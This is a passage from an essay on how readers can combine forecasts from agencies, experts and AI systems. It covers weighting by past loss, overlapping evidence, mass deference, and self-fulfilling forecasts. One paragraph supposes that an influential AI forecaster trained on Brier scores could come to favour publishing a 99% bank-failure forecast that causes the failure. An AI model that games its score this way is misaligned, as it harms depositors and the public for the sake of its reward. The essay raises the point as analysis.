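A stronger result holds for the Brier score. If the learning rate η is 0.5 or less, the reader's total loss exceeds the best source's by at most ln M / η, where M is the number of sources. In the proof, each source starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by e^(−η × loss) after each question. Because of how the Brier score curves, the same factor calculated from the reader's own loss is at least the weighted average of the sources' factors. The product of her factors over all the questions is therefore at least the total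 remaining weight divided by M. That total includes the best source's weight, so taking logarithms gives the margin. With two sources and a rate of 0.5, the margin is 1.39. Had the reader followed the rule from the first of the 100 questions, her total loss would have been at most 13.4, against 12 for the AI and 16 for the agency, without her knowing in advance which was better.

At a rate of 0.1 the guarantee is much weaker, with a margin of 6.9. A slow rate can still be the better choice, because the guarantee is only relative to the best single source. If the two sources make different mistakes, an average that gives substantial weight to each may beat both, and a weight of 0.88 on one source loses most of that benefit.

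Herrmann notes that the method requires outcomes the reader can observe, so it can't help with questions that never resolve. It also needs a sequence of events over which the sources can accumulate losses, and it works best when the reader's decision doesn't affect the event. A city dividing its disaster budget between hurricanes and heatwaves doesn't change the chance of a hurricane, but a government setting housing policy does change house prices. When a decision does affect the event, Herrmann suggests asking experts for a forecast under each option and treating the result of the option not taken as an unobserved outcome, but leaves open whether this would work.

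The guarantee has other limits for an ordinary reader. It is relative, so if every source in the pool is badly wrong, as they were about the 2016 election, her combined forecast will be too. It covers her total loss over many questions, all weighted equally, so it doesn't protect her on the one that matters most. The total losses of the agency and the AI must also come from the same questions, since an agency that forecasts only hard events will have a larger loss than an AI that also answers easy ones.

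People who trust political scientists and people who distrust them could both accept the method beforehand, because each group expects its own experts to gain weight. Herrmann advises policymakers to use it for forecasts and make decisions separately. Two parties can then agree on the chance of a recession and still disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting to avoid it.

### How much of the evidence overlaps

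If one source gives an event a 30% chance and the other gives it 10%, any weighted average of the two lies between those numbers. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) uses jars of marbles to show that the right probability is sometimes outside that range, and that it depends on how the two sources' evidence is related.

An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles. The organiser secretly marks one, and the question is whether the marked marble is white. She puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to the first expert. He can't tell which marble she marked, so if seven of the ten are white he gives a probability of 70%. She then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with nine new random ones and shows the jar to a second expert, who doesn't know what the first one said. If he also says 70%, a listener who hears both has two separate pieces of evidence. She should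 believe

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%.

When the event is not equally likely to happen or not at the outset, the formula has to allow for the starting probability r. For forecasts y and z it becomes

yz(1 − r) / (yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r).

The event's starting probability makes a large difference when the two forecasts are 30% and 10%. If it was 50%, both sources have found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 5%. If it was 20%, one source has raised it and the other has lowered it, and the combined probability is 16%. If it was 5%, both have found evidence for the event, and the combined probability is 47.5%, higher than either forecast. A reader who has no idea how often such events happen therefore can't combine independent forecasts properly, even if she knows that both are perfectly calibrated.

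Experts rarely have entirely separate evidence. In Weatherson's next case, the organiser replaces only some of the nine marbles before showing the jar to the second expert, so the experts share the rest. The exact answer requires a computer, but for an event that starts at 50%, he found that a weighted average of two simpler answers comes close. The answer for fully independent evidence gets a weight of k, the share of the evidence that is independent. The geometric average, which is the square root of the product of the two odds, gets a weight of 1 − k. Two forecasts of 70% combine to 84% if k is 1, to 77% if it is a half, and to 70% if it is 0.

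In the last case, one expert knows more than the other, but the listener can't tell which. One sees a jar of twenty marbles, and the other sees the jar after the organiser has removed ten of the unmarked ones. Weatherson calculated that the listener should roughly adopt whichever forecast is further from the starting probability. If one expert says 50% and the other 90%, she should believe 90%. Someone with little evidence will usually stay near the starting probability, so a forecast far from it suggests that the expert has seen more.

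The table applies these cases to an event that starts at 50%, together with the rule based on past loss.

| How the sources are related | 70% and 70% | 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 84% | 5% |
| Half the evidence shared | 77% | 11% |
| One better informed, unknown which | 70% | 10% |
| Weighted by past loss, rate 0.5, AI (30%) ahead by 4 | 70% | 28% |

The last row differs so much from the others because it applies to a different problem. Weatherson's experts never misjudge their evidence. Two who saw the same jar would always give the same forecast, and if the organiser replaced only one marble, their forecasts could differ by at most 10 points. Real forecasters often read the same bulletin and still differ by 20 points. One of them has interpreted it badly, and past losses are the best guide to which one. If they have different evidence and both interpret it well, Weatherson's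 formulas work better.

If two forecasters cite nearly the same sources, the reader should choose a number between their forecasts, closer to that of the forecaster with the better record. She should go outside that range only if she can name the separate evidence each has, such as an agency's unpublished hospital reports and an AI's survey of local newspapers. She should be most careful with the advice to adopt the stronger opinion, because a strong opinion doesn't always reflect strong evidence. Preseen and FutureSearch made some of their most extreme forecasts because they thought an event had already happened, but Metaculus confirmed that it had in only two cases.

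Weatherson doesn't know what the listener should do if the experts have seen each other's forecasts and still disagree. This can't happen in models like his, because experts who knew each other's forecasts would end up agreeing. An AI forecaster that has read the official outlook and still disagrees with it is in this position, so the reader has to rely on its record in past disagreements.

### The concession question before and after the vote

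In August 2026 a reader could have applied the same steps to the concession question. All five forecasts used the same criteria. None of the sources could have missed a decisive fact, because the election was still three months away. No source had much of a record on similar questions, so she had no good reason to give any of them extra weight.

She would still have had to decide how many of the five numbers to count as separate opinions. They average 27%, but three come from AI systems, whose errors tend to be closely related. If she counted the AIs once, at their median of 37%, the three kinds of source would average 23%, or 21% with a geometric average. All the sources had presumably followed much of the same political news, so there was little reason to go above 37% or below 14%.

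News reports after the vote gave conflicting impressions. The next morning, Political Wire's *A Big Win for Democracy* (2026) quoted the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who said that, as far as he had seen, Republicans had conceded their losses normally. Eight days later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that failing to concede might be more common than ever. The *Times* was writing about candidates in general, including House candidates, whom the forecast question excludes.

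Several candidates for governor or senator did refuse to concede at first. Doug Jones, the Democrat running for governor of Alabama, told reporters on election night that he would not concede (Everett 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*). *Drazan Not Conceding Governor's Race*, from the Oregon radio station KBND, reported the same of Christine Drazan, the Republican who lost that state's race for governor. She conceded that Friday (VanderHart 2026, *‘I’m back to work’*).

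The Alaska Senate race took longest. Rivas (2026, *Sen. Dan Sullivan campaign says it won’t concede Alaska Senate race*) reported on 16 November that the Republican senator would not concede until the state had certified the result. He conceded on 24 November, the day after certification, while pointing to investigations that were still open (Lars Hanson, Newsweek, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*).

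Someone who counted every candidate who had not conceded on election night might therefore have thought the event had happened. If losers have until certification to concede, Drazan and Sullivan no longer count. Jones would be only one candidate, even if he never conceded and his race counted as competitive. Metaculus does not appear to have resolved the question by early December, but it should resolve as no unless a second candidate in a close race also refused to concede.

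In that case the political scientists' corrected forecast will score 0.02, the crowd's 0.03, and the AIs' between 0.07 and 0.18. The humans will have done better, but one result is weak evidence. If the reader started with equal weights for the experts and the median AI, Herrmann's rule at a rate of 0.5 would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 51%. Only one other of the six questions Bright Line Watch asked its experts covers 2025–26, and it asks whether anyone would block an opponent from a statewide ballot. Neither outcome will change the weights much, because every source put the probability between 2% and 5%.

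## What happens to forecasts when most people defer to them

One farmer who adopts the official El Niño forecast doesn't change the forecast or the ocean. But when millions of people defer to the same few sources, they can make those sources less accurate and sometimes change the event being forecast.

### Copying the members with the best records

In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang describes a computer model in which deferring to the members with the best track records makes a group worse at forecasting. A group of scientists is trying to work out how often a coin lands heads, and the possible answers are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In each round every scientist tosses the coin once, and everyone can see her running Brier score, which measures how well she has predicted her tosses. The scientists differ in how well they interpret their own tosses and in how much weight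 they give to other members' opinions. They consult only the members with the best records so far, from the top 5% for the choosiest scientists to the top half for the least choosy. They learn those members' conclusions but not the results of their tosses.

Huang ran this model 600 times, for 100 rounds each, and compared it with one in which the members rank each other but use only their own tosses. The members who took advice were less accurate on average, and the group was much worse at recognising its experts. The members whom others consulted most were often not the most accurate, so an outsider who trusted the most respected member would often have trusted the wrong one.

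The trouble starts with early luck. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the group has 30 members. About two of them will see three tails in a row, and their records will look as good as the records of members who see three heads. Other members begin to consult these two, and their mistake spreads.

More tosses don't fully repair the damage, because by then the members' opinions are so similar that their scores barely differ. If the true figure is 70%, a member who says 70% needs about 84 tosses to lead one who says 50% by two standard errors, and about 8,400 to lead one who says 72% by the same margin.

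Huang tried two changes. When members waited until the 51st round before taking any advice, the group became much more accurate. At first it recognised experts as well as the group without advice did, but this ability weakened as opinions converged. When half the members chose their advisers at random, the improvement was smaller, because random advisers are often bad. Random assignment would also be hard to arrange, since no individual has a reason to volunteer for worse advice.

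A similar model by the philosophers Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman had a much better result, in which the most reliable members gathered evidence and the others learned to listen to them. Huang thinks the results differ partly because Bruner and Holman's members learn slowly, and only about people they have consulted, while hers can see everyone's record at once, as visitors to a leaderboard can.

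Huang's agents all collect their own evidence, so the model does not describe the general public. A farmer who follows an AI forecaster has no evidence of their own to neglect. The model better fits people who both make forecasts and read other people's, such as agency staff, traders, Metaculus members and the developers of AI forecasters. Developers can see which system is winning and copy its methods or its underlying model, and the errors of AI systems are already closely correlated. Early luck should matter less than in Huang's model if a leaderboard ranks systems only after hundreds of questions have resolved. But developers replace their models often, and each new one starts without a record.

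When everyone relies on one system, its mistakes also affect everyone at once, even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose ten hurricane forecasters each fail to warn of 5% of storms. If the towns on a coast are divided evenly among the ten and the failures are unrelated, about 5% of towns will get no warning in an average storm. If every town uses the same forecaster, the whole coast will get no warning in about one storm out of twenty. The average is the same, but rescue services can cope with a few unprepared towns much more easily than with a whole coast.

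### Who pays for the evidence

AI forecasters depend on evidence that other people collect. Alur and colleagues found that their system improved on market prices, scoring 0.075 against 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better), but it used those prices as an input. Douven thinks markets beat groups of language models because traders who know a subject keep betting as news arrives. DeepMind's hurricane model learned from public weather agencies' records and starts each forecast from their estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

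Free-riding on forecasts, or using them without helping to pay for them, affects each kind of contributor differently. Traders pay for their research out of their winnings, so an AI that reads the market price takes nothing from them directly. But they win that money from people who know less, so they will win less if casual bettors start asking an AI first. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to collect any.

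Reporters are more exposed than statistical agencies because they need readers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. Taxes fund the agencies, but people who get their forecasts from an app may not notice when a legislature cuts the budget of an agency whose data the forecasts use. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in three cities because it lacked the resources. AI did not cause this, but every AI forecast of US inflation depends on the prices the bureau collects, both to make the forecast and to score its accuracy.

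*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a decline in general knowledge could feed on itself. Someone who works through a hard problem learns the answer to her own case and adds a little to what everyone knows. An AI that gives her the answer removes most of her reason to do the work. General knowledge then shrinks, and the AI's advice becomes less useful because people need general knowledge to apply it. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough.

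Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of this work from MIT, suggests temporarily banning such AI if knowledge has fallen too far, then permanently capping its accuracy. In forecasting, a cap would mean deliberately making hurricane warnings worse. That would be very hard to defend while governments could pay for the buoys and aircraft instead. The model also implies that better ways of sharing what people know always help, which seems a better basis for policy.

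*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique, stresses that the collapse happens only under particular conditions, but it cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Forecasting is probably less similar to Stack Overflow than it seems, because most of the public has never contributed to a forecast, so their deference does not reduce the information that forecasts draw on. The contributors who could leave are mainly amateur forecasters and local reporters, since agency staff are paid to keep working. A second danger is that developers will train new models on text that older models wrote. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) explains that this tends to remove unusual cases first, which are the ones a forecaster of rare disasters most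 needs.

Groups may do well most of the time even if only a few people still check things for themselves. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) simulated groups facing a shared danger, whose members could pay to learn more about it. When information spread freely through a network, fewer members paid for it, yet the groups succeeded more often. They also became easier to attack with false information, which changed the behaviour of members who relied on what they heard but not of those who had paid for their own information. The groups recovered once the attack ended.

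People who stop forecasting may also lose the benefit of doing it. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An election forecast, unlike an El Niño forecast, might change the outcome it predicts by keeping voters at home. In the experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021), people who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain of the result, and fewer of them voted. Many were also confused. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote may have an 85% chance of winning, and 85% sounds like a landslide. According to Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*, the drop in voting appeared in an economic game when the probabilities were very high or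 very low.

Evidence from real elections is weaker. Westwood and colleagues also found that in 2016 Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and that people with this confidence were less likely to report voting, though some of them may have been less interested in politics to begin with. Westwood and colleagues accept in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper* that their work cannot show whether forecasts decided the election.

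Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win in 2016, and she lost Wisconsin by a margin equal to about 1.6% of the votes she received there. To have changed the result, forecasts would have had to keep at least that many more of her supporters at home, without discouraging Trump's. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, argues that polls are much more likely to influence voters in a primary with several similar candidates than in a two-party general election.

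A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will and withdraw their money. In March 2023 depositors tried to take $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day, after warnings about it had spread among investors. The bank had real losses, so the warnings were only part of the cause.

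The Brier score can reward harmful self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if depositors stay calm, and a 99% chance if a widely trusted forecaster publishes 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The forecaster can expect a score of 0.0196 for publishing 2% and 0.0099 for publishing 99%. Lower scores are better, so the 99% forecast scores better even though it makes the bank's failure almost certain. If a developer trained an influential system to improve its scores, and its forecasts reached the public during training, the training could favour such forecasts without anyone intending it.

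Epidemic warnings tend to prove false because people act on them. In September 2014 the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 Ebola cases by late January, or 1.4 million allowing for unreported ones, if nobody did more to stop the disease. The whole epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The projection was far off as an ordinary forecast, but it can't be scored as a conditional one because governments and villagers did act. Its defenders credit the warning with much of the difference, but new cases in Liberia were already falling before most of the new treatment centres opened, so the projection was probably too high even as a conditional forecast.

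Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of happening if the public expects none, and each 10-point increase in the published forecast lowers that chance by 6 points because people take more care.

| Published forecast | Chance of an outbreak once people react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

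The only honest forecast is 50%, because it is the only one that is still correct after people react to it. It prevents three outbreaks in ten, but it scores no better than answering 50% to every question. Forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally badly, although an outbreak is four times as likely after a forecast of 0%. Publishing 100% still isn't justified, because people who noticed the exaggeration would stop taking precautions.

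Readers should ask whether people's reactions to a forecast could change the event it predicts. If they could, a record built on weather or share prices is weak evidence of how well the forecaster will predict this event, and readers should look for two forecasts, one assuming that people act and one assuming that they don't.

### How people treat advice from machines

Whether mass deference is a danger depends on how readily people defer, and older experiments had mixed results. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

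Two large reviews suggest that both were right about some tasks. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people judging a human's work would rate it above the average for an AI's. The size of the aversion varied with the subject and the label given to the AI. The other review, described by MIT Sloan (2025), covered more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal tailoring. Forecasting usually meets both conditions, and MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example. Over-trust therefore seems a bigger risk for forecasts than for medical advice.

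*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people defer more to a language model when they see its reasoning. The 752 participants decided which job candidates a company would hire, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. In the second half of the experiment they also had an interview rating, which was the most important clue, and they knew that the AI did not have it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and about 81.5% of the time when they also saw its reasoning. A short version of the reasoning had as much effect as a long one.

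Like the engineer who knows about a failed safety test, these people had private knowledge. The interview rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without visible reasoning, but by only 15.0 points with the long version of the reasoning. Visible reasoning therefore made people lose some of the benefit of their private knowledge, though they kept most of it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants had to identify which ones. The table shows how often they accepted correct and incorrect answers.

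| What they saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't quite support this, since showing the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Presenting both sides did best at helping people spot wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, and the 7-point advantage over showing nothing is about one standard error. The format is promising for a forecast's rationale, but it needs a larger test.

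Participants' feeling of having understood the full reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but their verdicts were right only 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and their verdicts were right 67% of the time.

Other features of an answer can also increase trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied more on strongly worded answers than on hedged ones in every language it tested. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources helped people catch wrong answers, but citations also raised trust when they gave the answer little support. A forecast with 212 sources could have either effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*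 (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29).

Lack and colleagues suggest that people treat a system as something they could defer to because its step-by-step reasoning makes it look like a thinker. The researchers don't think this alone makes people defer, but they would stop offering such reasoning to users. For forecasts that would be a mistake, because readers need the rationale to check whether the system has misread the question or missed a fact.

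### Remedies

Agencies could make their forecasts before seeing any AI forecast, which would keep at least one independent opinion available. Suppose an agency would give an event 10% on its own, an AI gives it 30%, and the agency moves to 20% after reading the AI's forecast. A reader who sees 20% and 30% will think the two sources roughly agree. If the agency also publishes its original 10%, she can see that the two forecasts were originally 20 points apart.

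Agencies need to record officials' forecasts before the officials see the AI's, because asking them to think first isn't enough. Chen and colleagues' participants had all made up their minds before seeing the AI, and its reasoning still influenced them. But an agency should not use these initial forecasts as its main ones. The Hurricane Center's track forecasts would probably have trailed DeepMind's by even more if its forecasters had been unable to consult the model. The Center could make some forecasts without seeing the AI's, file them for scoring, and still give the public its best forecast. Doing this for one in three of its Atlantic storm-formation forecasts would produce about 220 comparisons a year. Officials could cheat by looking at the AI's forecast early, and this will become harder to prevent as AI enters the tools they use.

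A second remedy is to keep several different systems in use. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs by listening to one another and to an AI that learns from what everyone believes. If the AI updates too quickly, it learns beliefs that it has just shaped, and no way of weighting people's views reliably improves learning across different communities. In the model, several local systems, each learning from people who know one topic, always improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Because people in the model get one piece of evidence at the start and never find out who was right, the results apply better to questions about 2040 than to next week's hurricane, whose outcome people will soon see.

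Each reader has good reason to choose the most accurate forecasting system, so preserving variety requires someone to fund the others. The CDC's flu ensemble already preserves some variety, since Google's models joined those of the other teams without replacing them. Funding five services built on the same language model would add little.

Public scoring would do more than either of the other two, because without it nobody can tell whether they are working. It is also cheap. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes, and the Hurricane Center already scores its own forecasts and DeepMind's on the same storms. Few other agencies do anything similar. A fair system would put the same questions to agencies and AI forecasters at the same time, have someone outside both resolve them, and leave out events that the forecasts could change. It should also hold back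 rankings until the differences are larger than luck would explain, since a table that changes after every question would encourage the early copying seen in Huang's model.

Scoring could make officials more timid, because those who depart from the AI forecast and are wrong will look foolish, without the excuse of having followed it. Publishing the blind forecasts later, with scores, would give officials some protection, because they would get credit when they disagreed with the AI and were right.

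Scores could also help with the free-rider problem. A developer can run the same AI forecaster with and without one agency's data and compare the scores. If leaving out the data raised the average Brier score from 0.10 to 0.12, the agency would have a figure to show the legislators who set its budget, and a reason to ask the companies selling the forecasts to contribute.
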